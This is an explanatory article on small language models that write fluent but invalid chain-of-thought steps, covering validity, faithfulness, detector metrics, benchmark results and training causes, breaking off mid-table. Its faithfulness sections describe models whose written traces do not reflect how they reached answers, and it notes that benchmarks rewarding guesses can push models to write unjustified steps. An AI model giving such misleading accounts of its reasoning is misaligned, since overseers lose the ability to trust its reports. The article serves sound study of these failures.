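# Hallucination in small language models prompted with chain of thought: plausible but invalid reasoning and how to detect it

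## Small models, step-by-step prompting and what makes a step valid

A language model is a program that continues text. Chain-of-thought prompting uses instructions or worked examples to make the model write intermediate steps, called a trace, before its final answer. Small language models, which people can run on their own hardware, can produce traces that read like an argument even though one of the steps does not follow from what came before. Hallucination usually means output that a model presents as established when it is false or unsupported, though researchers disagree on whether the term covers invalid inferences. Anyone who relies on the written reasoning still has to check whether each step follows.

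### How a language model produces text

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these next-token probabilities, as *Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

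To generate text, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), and sampling can produce different traces for the same question. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes basic training as adjusting the model to make the actual next tokens in the training text as probable as possible. The objective does not directly reward truth or valid steps, which matter only so far as they make text easier to predict, although later training can add other goals. The model also conditions on the tokens it has already generated, so a wrong number in one step is part of the input to the next.

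The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that every parameter must be in working memory while the model runs, so larger models need hardware with more memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, and one with 540 billion takes up more than a terabyte. A developer can train a small model from scratch or by distillation, where a small "student" model learns to mimic a larger "teacher".

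*Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025) finds no widely accepted definition of a small language model and counts an 8-billion-parameter model as small, while *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets the limit at a few hundred million parameters. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets it at 7 billion because larger models typically need high-end graphics processors. It also reports a relative definition, 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest models of the day, which changes the limit every year. From here on, "small" means up to roughly 10 billion parameters, as a workable compromise.

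According to *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026), Eldan and Li showed in 2023 that models with 1 to 30 million parameters can write coherent stories after training on a corpus of synthetic short stories. Smooth writing is therefore weak evidence of competent reasoning, because even very small models can learn to produce it.

### Two ways to ask for steps

Standard prompting shows a model a few questions with their answers and then asks a new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a written solution between each question and its answer. In their best-known example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard version gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version includes the steps before the answer, explaining that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 and that 5 + 6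 = 11. The new question is about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. With the standard version, the model answered 27. With the chain-of-thought version, it wrote 23 - 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is right. The researchers used one set of eight examples, written by hand, for most of their arithmetic tests. The method doesn't change the model's parameters, which Wei and Zhou (2022) describe as one of its attractions in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*.

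The position of the steps matters. Wei and colleagues tested two large Google models, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and PaLM with 540 billion, and found that writing the reasoning after the answer gave about the same accuracy as writing no reasoning. Replacing the steps with a row of dots did no better. These results fit the way models generate text, since steps can influence an answer only if they are already in the text when the model writes the answer.

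Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that chain-of-thought prompting can work without worked examples. They began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step." Their procedure runs the model twice. The first run produces the trace, and the second receives the question, the trace and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that a program can extract the answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the instruction raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (presumably 175 billion parameters) from 17.7% to 78.7%. With eight worked examples, accuracy reached 93.0%.

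The prompt's wording also made a large difference. The shorter "Let's think" gave 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly worse than no added phrase. A poor score from a single wording may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model. All these figures come from very large models. Wei and colleagues observed in 2022 that smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains of thought.

### A wrong trace that reads like a right one

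Wei and colleagues show the output of two sizes of PaLM on the same school problem, which is to find how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets when she cuts up a 4-foot wire.

PaLM 62B restated that the wire was cut into 6-inch pieces, wrote that this meant 4 × 6 = 24 pieces, and answered 24. PaLM 540B restated that the wire was 4 feet long and converted this to 4 × 12 = 48 inches. It then restated the length of a piece, calculated 48 / 6 = 8, and answered 8.

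The two traces look much alike on a quick read. Both restate facts from the question, continue with "This means", show an equation and end with "The answer is", and neither hedges. The wrong trace is shorter, but many correct solutions are short too. The arithmetic is right in both (4 × 6 does equal 24), so checking it with a calculator would not reveal the error.

The step uses the wrong operation. Multiplying 4 by 6 would be correct if each foot of wire yielded 6 pieces, but a foot yields only 2 pieces of 6 inches. One way to expose such an error is to apply the same rule to different numbers. For a 1-foot wire cut into 12-inch pieces, multiplying the feet by the inches gives 12 pieces, when there is only 1. Working backwards from the answer also helps, since 24 pieces of 6 inches would need 12 feet of wire and this wire is only 4 feet long.

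The multiplication is the first error, meaning the earliest incorrect step in the trace. The last sentence, "The answer is 24", is false but follows from the line before it. Counting false sentences would give two errors, although the model made only one bad inference.

A model with 62 billion parameters is about six times the 10-billion ceiling for a small model today. In 2022 it was the middle of three PaLM sizes. Wei and colleagues chose the example to illustrate mistakes that the larger model fixed, so it shows what this kind of failure looks like but doesn't show how often any model fails this way.

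### Fluency, truth, validity, soundness and faithfulness

Fluent wording is grammatical and reads naturally. Fluency contributes most to plausibility, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the appearance of coherence and logical consistency, whether or not the reasoning is valid. Truth is a property of individual statements, so "A foot is 12 inches" is true regardless of the reasoning it appears in.

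*Validity and Soundness*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The premises need not be true. For example, it is valid to argue that all toasters are time-travel devices because all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, even though both premises are false. If we apply this definition to a reasoning trace, a step is valid when it follows from the question and the earlier steps.

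A sound argument is valid and has true premises. A trace is sound if every step is valid and every premise is either true or given in the question, since the facts in a word problem can be invented.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. It distinguishes faithfulness from validity, because a model may rely on exactly the steps it wrote and still be wrong.

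The wire problem can illustrate all five properties. The traces below are invented.

| Trace | Fluent | Statements all true | Valid | Sound | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The wire is 4 feet long, so she got 4 × 6 = 24 pieces," from a model that did multiply 4 by 6 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| "A foot is 18 inches, so the wire is 72 inches long and makes 12 pieces." | yes | no | yes | no | unknown |
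| "The wire supports tomato plants, so she got 8 pieces." | yes | yes | no | no | unknown |
| "Wire 4 feet be 48 inch, by 6 share, 8 piece she get." | no | yes | yes | yes | unknown |
| "4 feet is 48 inches, and 48 / 6 = 8 pieces," from a model that had memorised the answer 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Soundness is the only one of the five properties that implies others, since it means validity plus true premises. The last column has an entry only where the description includes how the model got its answer, because the text of a trace is not enough to determine that.

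People differ in how strictly they apply validity. "4 feet, so 48 inches" relies on the unstated premise that a foot has 12 inches. A strict logician would want that premise stated, but most people who check school arithmetic would accept the step without it. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of evaluation methods, found a wider split. Some methods require that the earlier steps entail a step, while others require only that the step not contradict them. A checker that looks only for contradictions will miss many steps that do not follow. It would pass the tomato-plant trace, because nothing about supporting tomatoes contradicts the figure of 8 pieces.

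Lee and Hockenmaier also separate validity from coherence, by which they mean whether earlier steps supply what a step needs. If a trace continues "Next, we add 42 to 16" without explaining where 42 came from, that step is incoherent. It may still be valid if a reader could work out the 42 from the question. Missing steps like this make a trace harder to check, but they don't make it wrong.

Many authors use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between a text and its source, or between a step and the question. Nwadike and colleagues use it in a causal sense, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes in terms of how the prompt influences the answer. A trace is faithful if that influence passes through the written steps, and unfaithful if the model can also use a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing this by changing a step that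 ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If we change 48 inches to 60 in the wire trace and let the model continue, a model that relies on that step should answer 10. If it still answers 8, the written steps are weak evidence of how it got there.

Correct answers and faithful traces do not always go together in human labels. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label traces from four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are 2024 models with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The experts judged 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers to be unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 traces with wrong answers to be faithful.

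These labels are imperfect because the experts could not observe the model's computation directly and had to judge from the text. More than half of the unfaithful cases (57.71%) were labelled "spurious reasoning chains", which covers gaps, contradictions and irrelevant steps. Many of these are closer to invalid or incoherent reasoning than to a hidden shortcut. A later audit, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), found that the unfaithful labels are concentrated on wrong answers, so automatic measures that seem to detect unfaithfulness are largely predicting whether the answer is wrong. These problems make the counts rough but don't invalidate the distinction itself.

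### Measuring a detector of bad steps

A detector is anything that flags steps as bad, whether a person, a program or another model. Suppose one reads 1,000 steps, of which 100 are invalid, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid steps | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Valid steps | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of steps that are invalid, here 100 / 1,000 or 10%. Recall is the share of invalid steps that the detector flags, 80 / 100 or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are invalid, 80 / 170 or 47%. The false positive rate is the share of valid steps that the detector flags, 90 / 900 or 10%.

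Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. This detector is right on 890 steps, or 89%, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 900, or 90%. *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* describes a more extreme case, in which 99% of examples belong to one class, so always guessing that class gives 99% accuracy.

Precision also changes with prevalence for the same detector. If recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, but only 10 of the 1,000 steps are invalid, the detector catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 valid ones. Its precision drops to 8 / 107, or about 7%. With 500 invalid steps, precision would be 89%, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence in the test data.

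Many detectors return a score instead of a verdict, and the user picks the threshold above which a step is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. Google's *ROC and AUC* describes AUROC as the probability that a random positive example, here an invalid step, scores higher than a random negative one. For example, if two invalid steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three valid steps score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the invalid step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5 / 6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower figure means the detector tends to score valid steps above invalid ones.

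That comparison of pairs does not depend on prevalence, so course notes from Stanford call the measure "agnostic to prevalence". Researchers disagree about whether this is an advantage. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* argues that it is, because random guessing scores 50% on any dataset and results stay comparable. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn that ROC plots can give a false impression of reliability when bad cases are rare. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* objects that the area under the curve gives no information about precision.

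The two sides mostly have different uses in mind. AUROC is a fair way to compare how well two detectors rank the same steps. Someone deciding whether to act on a flag needs to know the precision at the chosen threshold when invalid steps are about as common as they will be in use. The detector in the table would typically have an AUROC of 85% or more, but if 1% of steps were invalid, about 13 of every 14 flags would be false alarms.

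## Testing whether step-by-step prompting helps a given small model

The first test is to run the same questions with and without step-by-step prompting and compare the answers, which doesn't require reading the model's reasoning. If the steps help, accuracy should rise. A rise doesn't prove that every step is valid, because the model can reach a correct answer through a bad step. But if accuracy stays flat or falls on questions that take several steps to solve, there is little reason to trust the reasoning the model writes.

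### Comparing answers pair by pair

The direct and step-by-step runs should use the same model, questions and decoding settings. Keeping steps out of the direct run is the hard part, because current small models often write a worked solution unprompted. Many also have a "thinking mode", in which they write a long trace before the reply. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the software for Qwen3, a family of Alibaba models that starts at 0.6 billion parameters, turns this mode off by inserting an empty thinking block. The reply can still contain step-by-step work, as *HyperThink* (2026) points out, so a tight limit on output length is safer.

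Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, set token limits for three models, including the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On most benchmarks, the limit was 32 tokens for direct answers and 2,048 for step-by-step answers. Decoding was greedy, so random sampling did not affect the results.

For one benchmark, Kurtulush took 800 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 74.1% without step-by-step prompting and 78.7% with it. The model got 80 questions right only with step-by-step prompting and 44 right only without it. The other two counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the accuracies.

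| | Right with steps | Wrong with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right without steps | about 549 | 44 |
| Wrong without steps | 80 | about 127 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, uses only the 124 questions on which the two runs differ. If steps made no difference, each of those questions would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss, and we would expect about 62 on each side. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 80 to 44:

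$$p=2\sum_{k=80}^{124}\binom{124}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{124}\approx 0.0016$$

Kurtulush ran 15 of these tests, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. Dividing the usual cut-off of 0.05 by 15 (the Bonferroni correction) gives 0.0033, and this result is still significant at that level. The gain is therefore probably real, but it is small. Step-by-step prompting corrected 80 wrong answers and made 44 right answers wrong, a net gain of 36 in 800 questions. Someone comparing only the two accuracies could easily have missed this gain, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (71.0% to 77.0% and 75.8% to 81.4%).

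A model can also score the same with and without steps while getting different questions right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 90.5% both ways, but it got 39 questions right only with steps and 39 right only without. Steps can also lower accuracy. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested a model from Google's MedGemma medical family, which comes in sizes of 4 and 27 billion parameters, on 4,183 medical questions. The model got 512 right only with steps and 750 right only without, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

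### The 2022 results behind "fluent but illogical"

The term "chain-of-thought prompting" comes from Wei and colleagues, who compared it with standard prompting across models of very different sizes. Their main benchmark was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

| Model | GSM8K without steps | GSM8K with steps |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% |
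| GPT 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% |

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with around 100 billion parameters, and that smaller models did worse because their chains of thought were fluent but illogical. People still repeat the claim, for example in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). Even in 2022 the threshold was only approximate, since PaLM 62B tripled its score with chain-of-thought prompting.

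The figures for the smallest models are weak evidence about reasoning. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so PaLM 8B's drop of 0.8 points amounts to roughly ten questions. These models could hardly solve the problems even without steps, so their scores could not fall much. PaLM 8B improved with step-by-step prompting on eight of the ten arithmetic and commonsense benchmarks. Its largest gain was in judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, from 55.1% to 75.2%.

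Wei and colleagues reported the "illogical" reasoning of small models as a qualitative finding and did not measure how often it occurred. They counted types of error only for two larger models, PaLM 62B and LaMDA 137B.

They also noticed that small models often gave no final answer that a program could extract, because the text repeated itself or never reached a conclusion. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer options, LaMDA 420M scored 23.5% without steps and 8.3% with them. Guessing would score 20%, and a model that reasons badly but always picks an option should still score near that, so bad reasoning alone would not normally produce a score as low as 8.3%. If the extractable answers were right at the guessing rate, only about 40% of the outputs contained one. This rough estimate suggests that missing answers account for much of the fall.

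The 2022 results show only that worked examples did not help the small models of the time on GSM8K. How often those models wrote invalid steps remains unknown.

### Counting unreadable answers separately

It helps to sort each run's outputs into right, wrong and unreadable, and to note which unreadable ones hit the length limit. The tester can then report the unreadable rate and two accuracies, one over all questions and one over only the readable answers.

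In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of answer extraction affecting scores. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one worked example from GSM8K. The same solutions scored 3.0% when a simple rule looked for the dataset's answer format, four hash signs followed by a number, and 86.9% when a second prompt asked the model to return only its final answer.

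The rule could not find an answer in 96.5% of the outputs. Of the 3.5% it could read, about 86% were right, which is close to the prompt-based score. Someone who saw only the rule's overall score of 3.0% would wrongly conclude that the model could not do arithmetic. With 16 worked examples, the rule's score rose to 81.1% because the model had learned the answer format. The prompt-based score fell slightly to 84.5%, so the extra examples had not improved the model's mathematics.

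A scoring program can also extract the wrong answer. An early draft of Kurtulush's study reported that step-by-step prompting sharply lowered scores on MMLU and ARC. The scoring program took the first standalone capital letter from A to D, so when a trace went through the options in order, it recorded "A" whatever the model finally chose. The drop in scores disappeared after a correction.

The same fault may affect other results. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) tested nine models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Step-by-step prompting raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 65.5% on a task about what contract clauses imply, but lowered it from 53.7% to 37.7% on CaseHOLD, which asks for the right legal holding out of five. Vaddi's program also took the first valid label when an output contained several. It counted unreadable answers as wrong, and traces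 were limited to 512 tokens. Some of the CaseHOLD drop could come from scoring, but we can't tell how much from the published averages.

A model can also fail before its answer is scored, by never finishing its reasoning or by producing output in the wrong format. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B that kept reasoning indefinitely on a noticeable share of prompts. Without a limit, their benchmark scores were close to zero, so the testers cut off the thinking after 32,000 tokens. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a prompt that asked for reasoning reduced the share of Mistral-7B's outputs that were valid JSON from 70.4% to 7.3%.

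Unreadable answers belong in the overall accuracy because they are useless to the user, but they aren't evidence of an invalid step. For the paired comparison, one option is to run McNemar's test twice, once counting unreadable answers as wrong and once dropping every pair that contains one. If the conclusion changes, the result is due to formatting. Kurtulush dropped unreadable answers, which made little difference because they were under 1% of outputs in both conditions. Dropping 96.5% of outputs would leave a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

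### What steps do for newer models

Kurtulush's corrected results for the two small models look very different from those of 2022:

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B, without → with steps | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% |
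| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% |

With step-by-step prompting, both models beat the 56.9% that PaLM 540B scored on GSM8K in 2022, though they are less than a sixtieth of its size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the shrinking size threshold partly to developers fine-tuning models for chain of thought. The benefit extends beyond these five benchmarks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports that steps raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

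The gains are largest on problems where each calculation depends on the one before. Kurtulush sorted the GSM8K questions by the number of calculations they need and reported accuracy for Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger version of the 7B model. Without steps, its accuracy fell from 54.2% on one-calculation problems to 7.1% on those with seven or more, a group of only 14 questions. With steps, it stayed above 91% throughout. A test made up mostly of one-calculation questions could therefore miss the benefit.

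*When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) found a similar split on 15 benchmarks with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Step-by-step prompting helped a lot on mathematics, but several of the models did slightly worse with it on some other benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions). Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 improved on almost every benchmark, including GPQA, although two of the other models were larger, so size alone is a poor guide to whether step-by-step prompting will help.

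Qwen-2.5-7B's drop on HumanEval is the only large loss in Kurtulush's data, and Kurtulush calls it genuine but unexplained. The direct run allowed 256 tokens here, because a program does not fit in 32, so the test compares writing code immediately with explaining it first. In an earlier version of the scoring, leftover control tokens made correct programs crash and lowered Qwen-2.5-32B's direct score to 15.9%. The corrected score is 62.2%, which is still oddly below the much smaller 7B model's 74.4%. Repeating this test would be sensible before drawing conclusions about small models and code.

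### Allowing steps, asking for them and showing examples

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 88.6% on GSM8K when Pushkin and colleagues gave it only the problem, and 90.9% when they added "Let's think step by step." Kurtulush measured 23.1% for the same model when a short output limit kept it from writing steps. The two studies used different prompts and samples of questions, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 65 points. The model depends heavily on steps and writes them without being asked. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct benefited more from the added sentence, going from 67.3% to 81.4%. In one published trace, it states a wrong answer first and then writes reasoning that leads back to it.

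A tester who compares only prompts that request steps with prompts that don't would conclude that steps make little difference to Qwen's results. A better test has three conditions, with steps blocked, allowed but not requested, and requested.

Worked examples, the original form of chain-of-thought prompting, can now lower a model's accuracy. Pushkin and colleagues tried between 1 and 16 examples drawn at random from GSM8K's training set. Mathstral-7B, a 2024 Mistral model tuned for mathematics, scored 83.8% with no examples and at most 74.2% with them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also did worse with examples, scoring at most 87.6%. Both results held when a second prompt retrieved the answer, so poor answer extraction is not the reason. Llama improved from 67.3% to around 80% with examples, but the one-sentence instruction did slightly better.

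Pushkin and colleagues suggest that copying the style of someone else's solutions distracts a model that already has its own way of solving problems. Mathstral's results fit this explanation. With examples it had generated, it scored between 81.6% and 83.6%, far better than with the dataset's examples but no better than with none. The study covers one benchmark, and carefully chosen examples might do better than random ones. Even so, anyone who applies the 2022 method to a model with reasoning training risks underestimating the model's ability.

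### Models around and under 2 billion parameters

Results are more mixed at the smallest sizes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compared accuracy with and without steps on four tasks:

| Task | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without → with steps | Gemma 2 2B, without → with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 77.6% → 67.2% | 73.1% → 77.2% |
| Logical deduction | 64.2% → 67.6% | 62.4% → 62.2% |
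| Social | 85.8% → 85.4% | 78.6% → 81.2% |
| Sports | 66.4% → 74.2% | 67.2% → 76.4% |

The logical deduction row is the most informative because models often need the written steps to work out the answer. Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B and Gemma 2 9B gained between 10 and 24 points on this task. The two smallest models gained almost nothing, as we would expect if their reasoning steps were often invalid, although accuracy alone can't confirm that.

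The length of the reasoning can matter more than whether the model reasons step by step at all. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 function-calling tasks, in which the model reads a request, picks one of two to four software functions and fills in its inputs. The model got 44.0% right without step-by-step reasoning, 64.0% with up to 32 tokens of reasoning and 25.0% with 256 tokens. Both differences were significant (McNemar's test, p < 0.001).

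Qi also counted the kinds of error:

| Reasoning limit | Correct | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | Wrong inputs | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 30.5% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 3.0% |
| 32 tokens | 64.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 256 tokens | 25.0% | 28.0% | 18.0% | 27.5% | 1.5% |

Unreadable output was rare throughout, so the collapse came from the model choosing worse functions, not from formatting errors. On one weather task, it picked the right function after 32 tokens of reasoning, but after 256 tokens it called "photosynthesis.process", which was not on the list of available functions.

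This also happened with the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose accuracy rose from 40.5% to 82.5% and then fell to 18.0%. Qi attributes the collapse to poor reasoning. But the Qwen models never stopped before the limit, so the text may instead have drifted after the model had already chosen a function. Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), which usually stopped by itself, lost some accuracy at longer limits but stayed above its score without steps. A test at a single length could have shown steps to be very helpful or very harmful, so it is worth trying several.

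### How much is training, and how much is contamination?

VibeThinker-3B, which the Chinese company Sina Weibo released in June 2026, shows how much training can improve a small model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that the model scored 94.3% on AIME26, the 2026 edition of a difficult American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, scored 94.2%. SmolLM3, the same size as VibeThinker-3B, scored 41.0%, so parameter count cannot explain the result.

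The developers started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an existing model for code. They first trained it on several solutions per problem from stronger models, after filtering out traces with wrong answers or evidently invalid steps. They then used reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's attempts that earn a reward. In mathematics, the reward depended mainly on the final answer. Finally, they trained the model on its own best traces and then on following instructions. Rewarding the final answer improves exactly what AIME measures, but it trains the model much less directly to make each step follow from the previous ones.

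VibeThinker-3B did worse on questions that depend on broad knowledge. It scored 70.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 82.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 91.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning fits into few parameters more easily than knowledge does. Size can't fully explain the gap here either, because Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2% with only a billion more parameters.

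High scores can also come from benchmark contamination, where the training data included test questions or close copies of them. Kurtulush checked for this with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 19.2% without step-by-step prompting and 84.6% with it, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 14.1% to 79.5%. The gain remained at 65 points for both models, so memorised answers cannot explain it. A memorised method could still help, because the new problems keep the structure of the old ones.

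Contamination is a more serious concern for MMLU and ARC. When ARC-Challenge was released in 2018, no system scored significantly above the 25% or so expected from guessing. Kurtulush's three models scored between 82% and 95% without step-by-step prompting. Better models explain some of that rise, but the models may also have seen the questions in training. Scores this high also leave little room for improvement. The small change on ARC is therefore weak evidence that step-by-step prompting doesn't help with science questions.

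Xu and colleagues filtered VibeThinker-3B's training data by removing samples that shared runs of words with the test sets, but this method can miss reworded questions. The base model came out in 2024 and cannot have seen a 2026 exam, though the data used to train it further could have included it. As a further check, they tested the model on LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The model made four attempts at each of only 32 problems, and 123 of the 128 submissions passed every test. This is good evidence that the model can solve new programming problems, but only indirect evidence about its mathematics scores.

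## Why small models write plausible steps that do not follow

VibeThinker-3B solves competition problems that other models of its size cannot, so a low parameter count does not by itself make a model write invalid steps. Researchers have proposed more specific causes, several of which can contribute to the same invalid step. Most of the evidence comes from final answers, because reading thousands of traces step by step is slow, and this limits how firmly researchers can link invalid steps to a particular cause.

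### Training rewards likely text, valid or not

Most of the tokens a model learns to predict in a worked solution belong to its form, such as the restated facts, "This means", the equals sign and the closing sentence. These tokens are easy to predict because they recur in thousands of solutions. The choice between 4 × 6 and 4 × 12 in the wire problem takes up only a token or two, so a model can predict most of a solution well and still get that choice wrong.

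Training loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports the loss of Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, at the start of training on several sets of solutions to MATH problems. The loss was 0.57 on traces with correct answers from the larger Gemma-2-27B, 0.59 on traces that the larger model had written to be flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and 0.86 on correct solutions written by people. The small model predicted nonsense in a familiar style almost as well as good work in that style, and much better than correct solutions in a less familiar style. However, an average over all tokens can hide a large difference at the few tokens where the reasoning goes wrong, and these figures come from one model on one benchmark.

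Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a model errs after basic training, even if its training text contains no errors. They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and compare generating text with judging it. In the judging task, half of the texts come from the training data, and are therefore valid, and half are random picks from *E*. Any language model can act as the judge if we count a text as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. Then

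$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err with the subscript "judge" is the share of texts it misjudges. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training data give to the accepted texts. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after basic training, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

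The proof bounds each of the judge's two kinds of mistake. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the share of errors it accepts cannot exceed the probability that the model generates one of those accepted errors. The judge rejects a valid text only if the model gives it a probability at or below that threshold. The total probability of texts at or below the threshold differs by at most δ between the training data and the model. Part of the model's total is on errors, which counts towards err, and the rest is on valid texts, which can add up to at most |*V*|/|*E*|. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the bound 2 err(judge) ≤ err + |*V*|/|*E*| + δ.

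For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. If a model misjudged 20% of such claims and δ were zero, it would generate wrong birthdays at least 39% of the time. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them, and it will misjudge many that it saw rarely or never.

The theorem also covers invalid inference, because *E* can be any set of plausible texts, including traces with at least one bad step, but it implies much less about such errors. A model can learn the rule that makes 4 feet equal 48 inches, and the proof does not require a high misjudgement rate for rules. Kalai and colleagues classify such mistakes under "poor models", where the type of model cannot represent the rule or training has not found it. Their example is an old kind of model that predicts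 each word from the two before it. It cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" if the pronoun came earlier, so it must be wrong at least half the time on a balanced pair of sentences. They derive no comparable limit for a modern model with a few billion parameters doing school arithmetic.

The term |*V*|/|*E*| also weakens the bound for traces. Unlike a birthday, which has one correct date, a correct solution can take many forms. If valid texts are numerous compared with errors, the bound can fall to zero. The theorem therefore allows for invalid steps but does not predict how common they are.

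Later training can also reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than that answer. The same incentive could lead a model to write a step it cannot justify, since an unfinished trace earns no credit.

### Missing skills

A model may know how a solution should look and lack one of the skills it needs to write it. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by PaLM 62B and sorted them by the change that would have made the reasoning correct:

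| Type of error | Count | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic understanding | 20 | A ship sails out for 3 hours at 10 mph and returns at 6 mph. The model multiplied 3 by 6 and gave 18 as the hours needed to return. |
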